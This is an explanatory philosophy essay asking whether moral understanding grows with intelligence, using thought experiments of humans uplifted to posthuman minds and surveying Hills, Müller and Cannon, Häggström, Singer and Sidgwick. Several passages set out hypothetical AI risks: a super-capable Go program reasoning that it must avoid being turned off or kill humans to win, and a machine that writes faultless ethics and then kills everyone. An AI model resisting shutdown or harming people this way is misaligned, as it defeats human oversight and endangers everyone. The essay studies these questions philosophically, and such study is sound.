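# Does Moral Understanding Improve with Intelligence? The Thought Experiment of a Human Uplifted into a Posthuman Mind

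## What would it mean for moral understanding to improve with intelligence?

Whether moral understanding improves with intelligence is a question in ethics and in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many domains. Philosophers have long disagreed about the question. According to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Kant held that more rational beings have better insight into what is moral and better motivation to act on it, and Hume denied this. A modern version of the question involves an uplift, which is a large increase in an existing person's intelligence, by whatever method, until that person has a posthuman mind. A posthuman mind is one that began as human and has capacities far beyond any human's.

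In a post on his paper *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung gives a simple argument for answering yes. A smarter person should, other things being equal, reason better, learn better and know more, and there is no obvious reason why this would not include morality. He also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This history is weak evidence, since great scientists differed from their neighbours in more than intelligence. It also concerns what people did, whereas the argument concerns how well they reason. Most of the confusion around the question comes from treating moral reasoning and moral conduct as the same thing.

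### Belief, understanding, motivation and conduct

A person who becomes "more moral" might hold more true moral beliefs, understand better why those beliefs are true, care more about acting on them, or behave better. The story of an imaginary person, Ruth, shows how much someone can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

Ruth wonders whether she may eat meat. She asks a friend whose judgement she trusts, the friend tells her that it is wrong, and Ruth believes it. This case adapts one from *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), which surveys what might be odd about taking moral conclusions on trust. If the friend is right, Ruth now has a true moral belief, and quite possibly moral knowledge, but she doesn't know why eating meat is wrong. She therefore can't work out for herself whether she may eat oysters, and has to ask her friend again.

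Some years later, Ruth has worked through the arguments and can work out the moral question about oysters by herself. She also eats steak most weeks, and it doesn't trouble her. Dung describes people like this, who might be professors of moral philosophy with an excellent theoretical grasp of the subject but feel no pull to do what they say one ought to do. Later, eating steak begins to trouble Ruth and she wants to stop, but on Friday evening she orders it anyway. Philosophers traditionally call this last failure weakness of will.

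People can also behave well without a moral motive, or have the motive without moral understanding. Hills recalls Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give their customers the right change, but only one does so out of duty, while the other acts out of self-interest. She also quotes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is sincerely committed to avoiding sexism and racism but is bad at recognising either outside the egregious cases. A gain in any one of the four is therefore poor evidence of a gain in another, and a posthuman mind that behaved very well might still understand very little.

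### Hills on moral understanding

Of the four, understanding most needs a definition. Hills treats it as understanding why some moral claim is true, and she explains this in terms of what a person is able to do. Let the claim be that eating meat is wrong, and let the reason be that farming makes animals suffer for the sake of a minor pleasure. To understand why the claim is true, Ruth must accept both the claim and the reason, and in suitable circumstances she must be able to:

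1. follow somebody else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
2. give the explanation in her own words;
3. start from the facts about suffering and conclude that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. start from the facts of a similar case, such as egg farming, and draw the right conclusion about that;
5. start from the conclusion that eating meat is wrong and supply the correct reason;
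6. start from the conclusion about egg farming and supply the correct reason there.

Hills compares this set of abilities to know-how, which people acquire by practice and usually can't learn just by being told. Moral understanding also takes more than knowing why something is right or wrong. Ruth's friend could have told her the reason along with the verdict, and Ruth could have repeated both accurately but still been unable to work out what to think about eggs. Hills values understanding partly because it lets a person judge new cases correctly, and partly because it contributes to the moral worth of her actions. Someone who acts on her own grasp of the reasons does the right thing for the right reasons, which Ruth did not do because she deferred to her friend.

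The items on Hills's list are abilities to explain and to infer, which a large increase in general intelligence would probably improve. This seems to support the quick argument. But understanding, in Hills's sense, is also factive: nobody can understand why eating meat is wrong unless it is wrong. A brilliant mind with false moral premises could explain its conclusions clearly and apply them consistently to new cases, yet still lack moral understanding. An improvement in moral understanding would therefore require true moral premises as well as skill in moral argument.

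Many philosophers disagree with Hills and think that understanding why something is true is just knowing why it is true. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. If Sliwa is right about experience, people learn some of what they know about cruelty by suffering or inflicting it, and an uplift that added only reasoning power would not replace that experience. Whoever is right, Hills's list has the practical advantage of giving us separate things to look for in a mind that is supposed to have improved.

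### Instrumental and general intelligence

"Intelligence" is also ambiguous. Müller and Cannon distinguish its relevant senses in a paper on whether artificial intelligence threatens human survival. The standard argument that it does has two premises. The first is that machines far more intelligent than humans are a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but that the two premises require different readings.

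General intelligence is human intelligence to a greater degree, and it includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth having. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal set by someone or something else. Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier solves the problem of carrying out his orders and staying alive, while his general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

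Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. Those who fear such machines hold that it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but that it could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a program that can think about human psychology and the power supply would not also think about its goals.

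The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument about AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. As for the missing thoughts, he distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent agent can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will keep it from believing it. The same may hold for the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, which is false for an agent that measures utility in games of Go won.

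Häggström admits that in this reply he interprets words like "better" in terms of the agent's own goal, and that someone could object that moral words have a meaning independent of anybody's goals. The strength of his defence therefore depends on how well that objection can be answered.

The dispute matters less for the uplift of a human being than one might expect. Häggström himself writes that people lack clear insight into what their final goals are, if they have any, so the Go program is a poor model for an uplifted person. Many people also want to know what is right, among their other goals, and even a purely instrumental intelligence would pursue that goal. Whether they would make progress depends on whether there is anything to discover about what is right, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

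### What there might be to understand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines **moral realism** as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Many philosophers add that the facts must be objective. For questions about uplift, the useful version of this requirement is that some moral claims are true whatever anyone values or would value. Requiring moral facts to be independent of minds altogether would be too strong, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes, whether an act is wrong usually depends on mental things, such as the intention behind it and the pain it causes. On the useful version, an act can be wrong because of the victim's pain but not because onlookers disapprove of it.

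**Idealising subjectivism** holds that moral truth depends on the person. Someone should value what an improved version of themselves would value, where "improved" usually means better informed, clearer-headed and more consistent. People can therefore be wrong about what they should value, but two people's improved versions might still disagree.

**Kantian constructivism** locates the source of morality in rational agency. Its defenders hold that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to certain principles, such as respect for other rational beings, whatever they want. On this view, moral truths depend on reasoning but not on any particular person's desires. Christine Korsgaard is the best-known recent philosopher in this tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), she shares the usual scepticism about values that exist apart from agents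 but insists that the world contains things that can tell us what to do, namely people and other animals.

**Error theory** is the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that none of them are true. J. L. Mackie, who gave it its classic statement in 1977, thought that moral facts would have to be utterly unlike anything else in the world, since merely being acquainted with them would make a person pursue them. On his view talk about morality resembles talk about unicorns, which has a perfectly clear meaning and no unicorns to be about. Error theorists should expect a posthuman mind to see through morality, if its intelligence affects its moral beliefs at all. (Non-cognitivists, who reject realism on other grounds, think that moral claims express attitudes and do not purport to report facts.)

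While these positions concern truth, another pair concerns the link between moral judgement and motivation. Motivational **internalism**, as Bromwich (2013) states it, holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. **Externalism** denies that this link is necessary. Externalists can agree that moral judgements nearly always motivate people, but they attribute this to a further desire that most people have, such as the desire to be a decent person. They often cite the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but isn't moved by them. Bromwich mentions psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples. Internalists reply that the amoralist is either insincere or not really competent with moral words. Most internalists also hold a weaker view than Bromwich's definition might suggest, allowing that other desires can outweigh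 moral motivation and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it altogether.

Specialists disagree about these questions. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism.

### What would guarantee good conduct

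Häggström lists three conditions that would have to hold for intelligence to guarantee good behaviour. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it must be compelled to act on it. He calls these conditions together the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical that they hold. In a footnote he remarks that a universe would have to be very benign for its laws of nature both to permit intelligent beings and to ensure that all the sufficiently intelligent ones strove towards the good.

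Häggström calls the conditions realism, cognitivism and internalism, but he uses the last two terms in unusual senses. Most philosophers use "cognitivism" for the view that moral judgements can be true or false, whereas he means that intelligent agents can find out which ones are true. His internalism is far stronger than the usual kind because it requires that knowledge of morality determine what the agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides everything else. Even with internalism as ordinarily defined, only about 27 per cent of metaethicists would accept both realism and internalism if their answers to the two survey questions were unrelated. Dung thinks it clear that realists lean towards externalism, which would make the true figure lower.

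Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, if error theorists are right, an agent might be superb at learning and act on everything it took to be right, but its intelligence could not guarantee good conduct because there would be no such thing.

Moral truths might also exist without anyone being able to know them. Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" (2006) gives some support to this possibility. Evolution shaped human moral thinking in ways that helped people cooperate and survive. If moral truths are independent of that process, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our beliefs to match them, and a more intelligent descendant of ours would be reasoning from the same unreliable starting points. Some realists reply that cooperation and social bonds may really be valuable, in which case the match is no coincidence. Others point out that people have justified beliefs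 about abstract physics and mathematics, even though evolution did not select for either. The second reply offers more hope that an uplift would improve moral understanding, because it appeals to general cognitive abilities, which an uplift would increase. But physicists can test their beliefs with experiments, and it isn't obvious what could serve as a test in ethics.

Motivation can also fail on its own, as it did for Ruth during the years she ate steak untroubled. Dung argues that even a strict internalism would not solve this problem, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what intelligence will cause an agent to want. A machine might write faultless moral philosophy and then kill everyone without hesitation. The strict internalist could add only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung finds this no comfort, and he is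 surely right if the worry is about how the machine will act.

The requirements for understanding are weaker. There must be moral truths, and an agent must be able to learn them and the reasons behind them by becoming more intelligent, whether or not the agent then acts on them. These truths need not be the kind realists believe in. For a subjectivist, a person could gain moral understanding by learning what her own improved self would value, and for a constructivist, by learning what rational agency commits her to. According to Hills, a person who understands why something is wrong must judge that it is wrong, but a strict internalist will say that the untroubled Ruth makes no such judgement. On that view she lacks moral understanding by definition, though she can do everything else on Hills's list. Externalists, and internalists who allow that motivation can be defeated, need not say this.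 On their views, a posthuman mind could understand morality better than any human ever has and still not act on it.

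## What is the uplift thought experiment, and what can it test?

Nobody has yet become posthuman, so we can only imagine how an uplift would affect a person's moral understanding. Several writers have done so, and none clearly originated the thought experiment. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, asks readers to imagine gradually becoming posthuman. Their memory and concentration improve, and they are astonished at how many of their beliefs they have never examined. They watch less television, take up the saxophone and start campaigning for political prisoners. By the age of 170 they are inventing new art forms and belong to a large voluntary organisation that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

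Bostrom tells this story to show that becoming posthuman could be good for the person who does it. He doesn't offer it as evidence that intelligence improves moral understanding, and it would be poor evidence, because the person's health, intelligence and emotions are enhanced together. His posthumans are always ready to feel with those who suffer, so we can't tell whether they help wild animals because they are more intelligent or because they are kinder.

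Others use the thought experiment for different purposes. Nick Land, for example, uses a pill to raise the question of whether to accept an uplift at all. To learn about moral understanding, it helps to imagine one person and improve one thing about them at a time.

### Martin's uplift

Martin is a 45-year-old bus driver who eats meat most days and sees nothing wrong with it. When his daughter asks why, he says that farm animals don't feel much and that people need meat to stay healthy. He also hates cruelty, and he hasn't spoken to one of his neighbours since he saw the man beat his dog. His uplift has five stages.

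Martin first gains speed and memory. He thinks a thousand times faster and recalls everything he has ever read or said. He has no new information about pigs, but over the Sunday roast he now remembers exactly what he shouted at his neighbour, and he wonders whether it applies to him. If he changes his mind, it looks like discovery, since everything he used was already in his head. He may well not change it, because he can also find excuses faster. In an earlier essay, Bostrom wonders what Beethoven or Goethe would be like if they were still alive, and says they might have become rigid old grumps who talked only about the achievements of their youth.

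Next, Martin learns everything that biologists know about farm animals and everything that doctors know about diet. Suppose he finds out that pigs suffer a great deal and that he would be perfectly healthy without pork. Both of his reasons for eating pork are then gone, so he concludes that he shouldn't. He may also find out that mussels have no brain, and eat more of them. This stage contains the clearest discovery in the whole uplift, because Martin was simply wrong about pigs. We also learn the least from it about the nature of morality, because his moral views needn't have changed at all, and realists, Kantians and subjectivists can all describe what happened in the same way.

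Martin then becomes better at reasoning than any human philosopher. He sees that he can't consistently believe that it is wrong to hurt a dog for fun, that pigs suffer as dogs do, that the difference in species doesn't matter, and that it is fine to hurt pigs for the pleasure of eating them. He has discovered a conflict, but he can't work out from logic alone which belief to give up. He could stop eating pork, or he could decide that he was too hard on his neighbour. He also meets arguments that are new to him, such as the argument that a pig with a pleasant life and a quick death has done better than a pig that never existed. Whatever he decides, he will feel that he has worked out the answer. A subjectivist will say that he kept the convictions he held most strongly, and that another bus driver might have kept different ones without being mistaken.

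*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* offers a question for psychologists that is a useful test for cases like this. Could a series of arguments lead people to radically different moral views that satisfy them, if they endorsed every premise along the way? When Martin changes his mind this way, the change looks like discovery because the old Martin could have checked each step, given enough time and patience.

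The test becomes harder to apply when Martin gains access to what other beings experience. He spends a day as a pig on its way to slaughter and comes back certain that eating pork is wrong. Perhaps he has understood something for the first time. Sliwa's view that first-personal experience contributes to moral understanding would support this possibility, and Bostrom suggests that we may be as unable to appreciate posthuman emotions as children are to appreciate romantic love. But the old Martin couldn't have checked this step, and experiences can change people without teaching them anything. Food poisoning from oysters may put someone off them for years without teaching that person anything about whether eating them is wrong.

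We could tell the difference by waiting until the horror has faded and then asking Martin what he learned. If he can give a reason and apply it to animals whose lives he hasn't shared, such as laying hens, he has the kind of ability that Hills counts as moral understanding. If he can only say that it was horrible, he has probably acquired an aversion. The choice of experiences also matters, since a day as a wolf might have made Martin more enthusiastic about eating meat.

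Finally, Martin gains the power to edit his own desires. Suppose he has already concluded that eating meat is wrong, and he deletes his craving for bacon. This removes his weakness of will without changing his verdict. Suppose instead that he deletes his concern for animals because it makes meat less enjoyable, and then finds that he no longer objects to eating pork. His verdict has changed, but he hasn't learned anything about whether eating meat is wrong. The case is harder if Martin increases his compassion because he thinks a better person would have more of it, and then finds that he can't bring himself to eat eggs either. He has discovered something only if he was right about what a better person would feel. Bostrom admits that, outside clear cases such as curing suicidal depression, what people count as an emotional enhancement often depends on their normative beliefs.

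Throughout all this the posthuman has to remain Martin, or his verdict will tell us nothing about where Martin's own moral thinking led. Bostrom makes the point with an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, who couldn't turn into Joseph Haydn without losing his memories, his goals and his whole personality. He thinks the case for survival is strongest when:

- the changes add capacities without taking any away;
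- they happen gradually;
- the person freely and competently chooses each one;
- the person can still exercise the old capacities from time to time;
- the old memories and many of the basic desires remain;
- many relationships remain as well;
- the whole transformation fits the person's life story.

These conditions are sensible, and Bostrom doesn't insist on meeting all of them. He compares an uplift with growing up, which changes people enormously but which nobody regards as a disaster for the child. However, the condition about basic desires affects what the case can test. If Martin must keep many of his starting values to count as Martin, his final verdict will probably partly resemble them, whatever the truth about morality. That makes the already-present claim, that an agent's existing values or rational capacities fix the morality it would reach, look more plausible than it should.

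### The nicest human

Martin's verdict on pork is also a poor guide to how safe he would be to live with. In an online exchange about uploading human minds to computers, a pessimist argued that even the nicest human, given superhuman abilities and millions of years of subjective time, might destroy everyone else by mistake. The uplifted person might run a physics experiment that went wrong. Or they might merge everyone into a hive mind, because they calculated that it was probably for the best and because they were bored of talking to people who seemed to them to say only one word a week.

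An optimist replied that a vastly more capable mind would be much better at assessing risks and at moral reflection, so it should be able to make such mistakes extremely rare. He doubted that there was any moral truth for this reflection to reach. The pessimist answered that the mind would still be human, that even the most intelligent humans make mistakes, and that no human has yet had the power to rearrange the solar system.

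The pessimist's physics experiment goes wrong because of ignorance about physics, and greater intelligence is an obvious remedy for that. The pessimist's other example, the hive mind, need not involve any factual error. If it is a mistake, it is a moral one, and the optimist can't assume that intelligence would prevent it, because that is what the optimist and pessimist disagree about.

Even with physics, the optimist's case depends on a great deal of improvement. A mind that ran a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal mistake every year would have about a 63 per cent chance of making one within a million years. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, it would have to reduce the annual risk to about one in a hundred million. Being nice would not be enough to achieve this, but perhaps the mind could do it, especially if it kept learning.

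### What each view predicts

A thought experiment can make philosophers say what they would expect to happen, and therefore what would count as evidence against their views. It can't show what Martin would actually conclude, because whoever tells the story makes up the ending. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, the computer engineer Wei Dai describes metaethical views largely by where intelligent beings would end up if each view were true. At one extreme, there are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences. A more modest possibility is that each person's values settle after reflection, but different people settle on different values. Or even one person's values might not settle, so that Martin's final values would depend on details such as whether he had a cup of coffee before he started. At the other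 extreme, there are no facts even about what is rational.

To compare the earlier views, we need two more characters. One, Ines, thinks that the strong may use the weak as they like and that pity for animals is sentimental nonsense. She spends her holidays at bullfights. The other is an alien descended from solitary hunters that begin life by eating their siblings. It has never felt pity for anything, and it cares most about the size of its territory. All three characters go through the same uplift, except that nobody edits their desires.

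| View | Martin alone | Martin and Ines | The alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism, if intelligence gives access to moral truths | His verdict moves towards the truth, however far that is from his starting values | Their verdicts converge | It reaches the same verdict as the humans, but may not care |
| Kantian constructivism | He accepts the principles to which acting for reasons commits him | They converge on those principles | It accepts the same principles, if it acts for reasons |
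| Idealising subjectivism | His verdict comes to fit his own starting values, once he is informed and consistent | They converge only as far as their starting values overlap | It goes its own way, and any agreement with the humans needs some other explanation |
| Error theory | He stops believing that anything is morally wrong | They both stop, but may still want different things | It stops too, if it ever had moral beliefs |

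The condition in the realist's row matters because realists who think no one can know moral truths can accept any outcome. The thought experiment therefore tests realism only in combination with some optimism that moral truths can be known.

Error theorists also expect a kind of convergence, in which Martin, Ines and the alien all become moral atheists. Whether agreement between uplifted minds vindicates morality therefore depends on what they agree about.

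### The shared inheritance

Suppose that Martin and Ines both conclude that eating pork is wrong. They might agree because of what they already had in common, despite their differences. Both have human brains, dislike pain, and grew up depending on other people who expected them to behave. Ines may also already care about some animals, such as her dog. If evolution and upbringing gave them both some capacity for compassion, then greater knowledge and consistency might lead them to the same verdict even if the only truths for them to find were facts about themselves.

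A reader commenting on *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* raised the possibility that intelligent beings in general might have no common values to discover, even if most humans, once consistent, turned out to have similar preferences. Another reader pointed out that even widespread agreement among intelligent species could have an evolutionary explanation. The problem is worse with Martin alone, because there is no one to compare him with. Given the same verdict from him, a realist will say that he found the truth, and a subjectivist will say that he found out what he really cared about.

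Some invented numbers show how little the agreement would tell us. Call the hypothesis that any sufficiently intelligent mind could find the same morality "universal morality". Suppose that Martin and Ines would have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing about pork if there were a universal morality, and a 70 per cent chance if there were only a shared human inheritance. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should then raise their confidence in universal morality from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent when Martin and Ines agree. Disagreement would be more informative. It would reduce the same person's confidence to 40 per cent, because Martin and Ines would have failed to agree even with all their common humanity to help them. (A determined realist could always reply that one of them needed a bigger uplift.)

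The alien is the control case because it lacks the inheritance. Suppose it has the same 80 per cent chance of agreeing with the humans if there is a universal morality, but only a 10 per cent chance if there isn't. Its agreement would raise confidence in universal morality from 50 per cent to about 89 per cent. The exact figures are less important than the ratio between the two chances of agreement.

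The blogger hazemhasan argues for a test of this kind in *Awesome Evidence for Morality*, on the grounds that if minds with very different architectures had the same moral intuitions, that would be some evidence both for the intuitions and for the existence of moral truths. In a copy of the essay posted as *Could we find evidence for moral realism*, hazemhasan suggests starting with a fruit fly, whose 139,255 neurons scientists had mapped by 2024, and scaling its mind up to a human level or beyond. Researchers would then do the same with an octopus and other organisms, and could add AI systems to the comparison. Even agreement that a particular theory, such as utilitarianism, was false would be some evidence.

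These would be imperfect controls. Fruit flies and octopuses evolved on the same planet as we did, and they may share more with us than the alien does. It's also unclear how much of a fruit fly would remain once it had a human-level mind, and hazemhasan concedes that the phrase about scaling up assumes a lot. AI systems have a more obvious problem if they learned from human data, since they too would have inherited traits from humans.

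A more serious difficulty is that cooperation is useful for almost any goal. Intelligent beings might all come to approve of keeping promises and sparing the weak because doing so helps them get what they want. hazemhasan accepts that this could explain their agreement, but replies that convergence would only shift the odds, not prove that morality is universal. That is correct, but the size of the shift depends on how likely agreement would be under other explanations. If the usefulness of cooperation gave the alien a 40 per cent chance of agreeing with us even without a universal morality, its agreement would raise our confidence in universal morality only to about 67 per cent.

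We can partly deal with this by asking the alien for its reasons. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision* describes two imaginary AIs, Angel-4 and DeepSaint-2, that both decide against occupying many star systems, but for different reasons. Angel-4's reasons may be strategic and involve acausal trade, a kind of bargain between agents who predict each other's choices without communicating. Similarly, the alien might refuse to eat pigs because it expected any stronger species to treat it as it treated pigs. Martin and the alien would then agree about pork for quite different reasons. The difference would show if we asked the alien about a case in which no stronger species could ever find out what it did.

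Readers of *Could we find evidence for moral realism* also worried about where the uplifted minds would come from. Someone who can design minds can presumably design them to believe any ethical theory. Evolving the minds instead might not help, because natural selection could favour intelligent minds that believed they ought to have as many descendants as possible. After enough generations they would all believe this, but their agreement wouldn't show that it was true. Other readers doubted that selection would act so directly, since it hasn't produced that belief in humans. A sensible experimenter would still want minds with many unrelated origins, and would be suspicious of any moral view that helped its holders multiply.

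One reader thought that if a super-philosopher came up with a good argument for a moral claim, the evidence would be the argument, not the number of other minds that accepted it. This seems right when we can follow the argument. When we can't, agreement between minds that share neither an origin nor a motive for agreeing may be the best evidence we have. Even then, agreement wouldn't settle whether realists or Kantian constructivists are right, since both expect the alien to agree.

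### Does the set-up build in its answer?

The same discussion produced an objection to the whole method. It isn't clear that anyone could set up the experiment without assuming the answer, because somebody had to decide which changes to Martin would count as improvements. Why does he spend a day as a pig and not as a wolf? Why would we say he had improved if he gained compassion, but that something had gone wrong if he gained indifference? If the reason is that compassion is good, then the experiment assumes the moral conclusion it is supposed to test.

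Giving up the idea that moral understanding can improve would be worse. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) considers the view that an act is wrong for you simply because you disapprove of it. On this view, nobody could be mistaken about what was wrong for them, so reflection would be pointless. Everyone would already be as morally discerning as possible, which very few people believe about themselves. Even before his uplift, Martin would understand the morality of eating pork as well as anyone ever could.

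The philosopher David Enoch has pressed the objection hardest, particularly against idealising subjectivists. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains Enoch's argument with a watch. It makes sense to repair a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct and there would be nothing to repair. Subjectivists think that a person's attitudes make things valuable in roughly this way, so they need to explain why they consult improved attitudes instead of the ones people actually have. Enoch suspects that they have no better answer than that the improved attitudes give more respectable results. The charge applies to anything built on idealised attitudes, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought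 better.

Sobel has the best reply. He says that subjectivists improve people's information so that their desires respond to what the options would be like. He compares this with finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have them clear their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and change the order of the tastings. These steps all improve the test, and none requires the tester to have a favourite flavour in mind, so the test could be double-blind. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose fully informed desires, since critics constantly complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

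The reply is persuasive for ice cream. Sobel defends it mainly as a claim about what is good for a person, though he thinks it also works for reasons to act. Enoch was not convinced, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Realists have a problem too. They can say that improvement means getting better at detecting moral truths, but to know which changes would make Martin a better detector, they would already need to know some of those truths. They have no separate source to check him against, as a watch repairer does with other clocks.

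Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, raises a related problem for Bostrom. We can judge posthuman lives to be better than ours only by values that we and the posthumans share, and values we can't conceive of can't give us reasons. If Martin's final verdict rests on ideas that no human can follow, we can't tell from the verdict alone that it is an improvement. We could at most trust it because of how he reached it, which makes it more important that the steps be fair.

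Sobel's tasting suggests how to make them fair. Whoever designs the uplift should describe every improvement without using moral terms, and should commit to the list before learning what Martin concludes. Speed, memory and factual knowledge easily meet this standard. Better reasoning does too, if we measure it by success in mathematics and science, where there are independent checks. Access to experience meets it only in part. We could check whether Martin's day as a pig was accurate by seeing how well he then predicted what pigs would do, and we could choose the animals by lottery, so that he might spend the day as a wolf instead. But we couldn't check in this way how much the experience ought to influence him. Editing desires doesn't meet the standard, because there is no non-moral measure of whether desires have improved, so if Martin gives up pork only after editing his, we learn only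 which desires he chose to edit.

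## Could a smarter mind discover moral truths that its values did not already contain?

Martin hated cruelty from the start, so a subjectivist can say that the uplift only showed him what he already cared about. Ines, who thinks that the strong may use the weak, is a harder case for the subjectivist. Suppose she came out of an uplift believing that bullfights are wrong, and nothing in her starting values explained the change. She would seem to have learned something about morality that those values did not contain.

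Realists who expect this to happen need roughly four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone values.
2. A mind can come to know some of these truths by reasoning.
3. This reasoning doesn't take all its moral starting points from the values the mind already has.
4. A large increase in intelligence makes a mind better at this kind of reasoning.

If all four are true, Ines would probably learn some moral truths from an uplift, including ones that contradict her starting values. Most of the dispute is about whether reasoning can itself supply moral starting points. Consistency can't supply them, since Ines could have perfectly consistent values and still enjoy bullfights.

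### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) compares beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. He illustrates this with counting. Baboons reportedly keep away from a thicket if four hunters go in and only three come out, but they lose track when the group is larger. Our ancestors could count a little further, which helped them survive. They had no idea that counting would lead to fractions, irrational numbers and the differential calculus, but each of these follows from what came before.

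Singer thinks ethics may have developed in a similar way. He imagines someone in an early tribe who says she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. When the others ask why, they won't accept "because it benefits me", so she has to give a reason that could satisfy the whole group, such as "great warriors deserve more nuts". That reason also applies to anyone else who fights as well as she does, and it will count against her when she is too old to fight well.

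Once people are used to giving reasons like this, somebody will eventually ask why those reasons apply only within the tribe. For example, the law in much of Europe once prevented foreigners from inheriting property. The French National Assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited the right to citizens of countries that gave French citizens the same right, but France dropped that restriction in 1819. How well history as a whole fits this pattern is disputed. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, calls it the dominant view of moral progress and argues for a more pluralist one. Singer concluded that any rational being could in principle see that its own interests are no more important than the similar interests of others. He expected rational social beings in remote galaxies to tend towards impartiality as well.

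Ines can follow this reasoning a long way without giving up bullfights. Her principle that the strong may use the weak already has the form the tribe demands, because it applies to everyone. It would also allow stronger aliens to use her, and if she sincerely accepts that, nobody can accuse her of making an exception for herself.

In 1981 Singer argued that a principle like Ines's is either just a preference, which we should weigh against everyone else's, including the bull's, or a claim about objective values, which he found as mysterious as Mackie did. He withdrew this argument in a 2011 afterword. He pointed out that saying my interests are one set among many describes the world, but saying they are no more important than yours makes a moral claim. If no moral claims are true, this one isn't either, and the preference for weighing everyone's preferences equally is just another preference.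 He added that someone could think it always wrong to push a stranger to his death, even to save many lives including their own, without giving their own interests any extra weight. Singer concluded that he could not have the impartiality he wanted without objective moral truths.

### Sidgwick's axioms

For an example of what objective moral truths might look like, Singer turned to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick searched common moral beliefs for any that a careful thinker could see to be true without inferring them from something else. Everyday rules such as "help other people" failed, as Suikkanen explains in a review, because they give no guidance when they conflict and because agreement about them depends on cultural fashion. Sidgwick wanted axioms with clear terms that still seemed self-evident after careful reflection, that were consistent with one another, and that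 other competent thinkers didn't dispute. Singer picks out three:

- If an act is right for me and wrong for you, there must be some difference between our cases besides the fact that we are different people.
- We should care equally about all parts of our conscious lives, so that later counts neither more nor less than now.
- We should regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about.

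Ines already accepts the axiom about fairness. The axiom about everyone's good would require her to give up her holidays, at least if a bull's good counts, as Sidgwick thought it did. Nothing in her starting values supports this second axiom, so it is the kind of truth she would have to discover through an uplift.

Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* that we can't avoid accepting some truths that are neither true by definition nor open to experiment. For example, when we know that an argument is valid and has true premises, we have a decisive reason to accept its conclusion. No experiment shows this, and Parfit denied that it is a tautology, but somebody who rejected it could hardly reason about anything. If there are truths about what we have reason to believe, there may also be truths about what we have reason to do.

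Singer illustrates the idea with a man who notices the first signs of a toothache just before a month on an island without a dentist. An hour's mild discomfort at the dentist today would spare him a month of agony, but at the moment he only wants to avoid immediate discomfort. It is hard to deny that he has a reason to go, even though going would satisfy none of his present desires. Subjectivists can reply that a better informed and clearer-headed version of him would give some weight to next week's pain, since it will be his. The example therefore supports prudence better than it supports concern for everyone, because the bull's pain will never be Ines's.

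Sidgwick's method seemed to give reasons for egoism as well as for utilitarianism, as Andes (2019) explains in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*. It seemed self-evident to him that a person should aim at her own good, and equally self-evident that she should aim at everybody's. He called this the dualism of practical reason and never resolved it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) make the most ambitious recent attempt in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, arguing for impartiality over egoism. Hauskeller (2015) observes in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* that they are defending the objectivity of one particular moral judgement. This is a more modest task than defending morality as a whole, but it would be enough to change Ines's mind.

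### Parfit's hope for agreement

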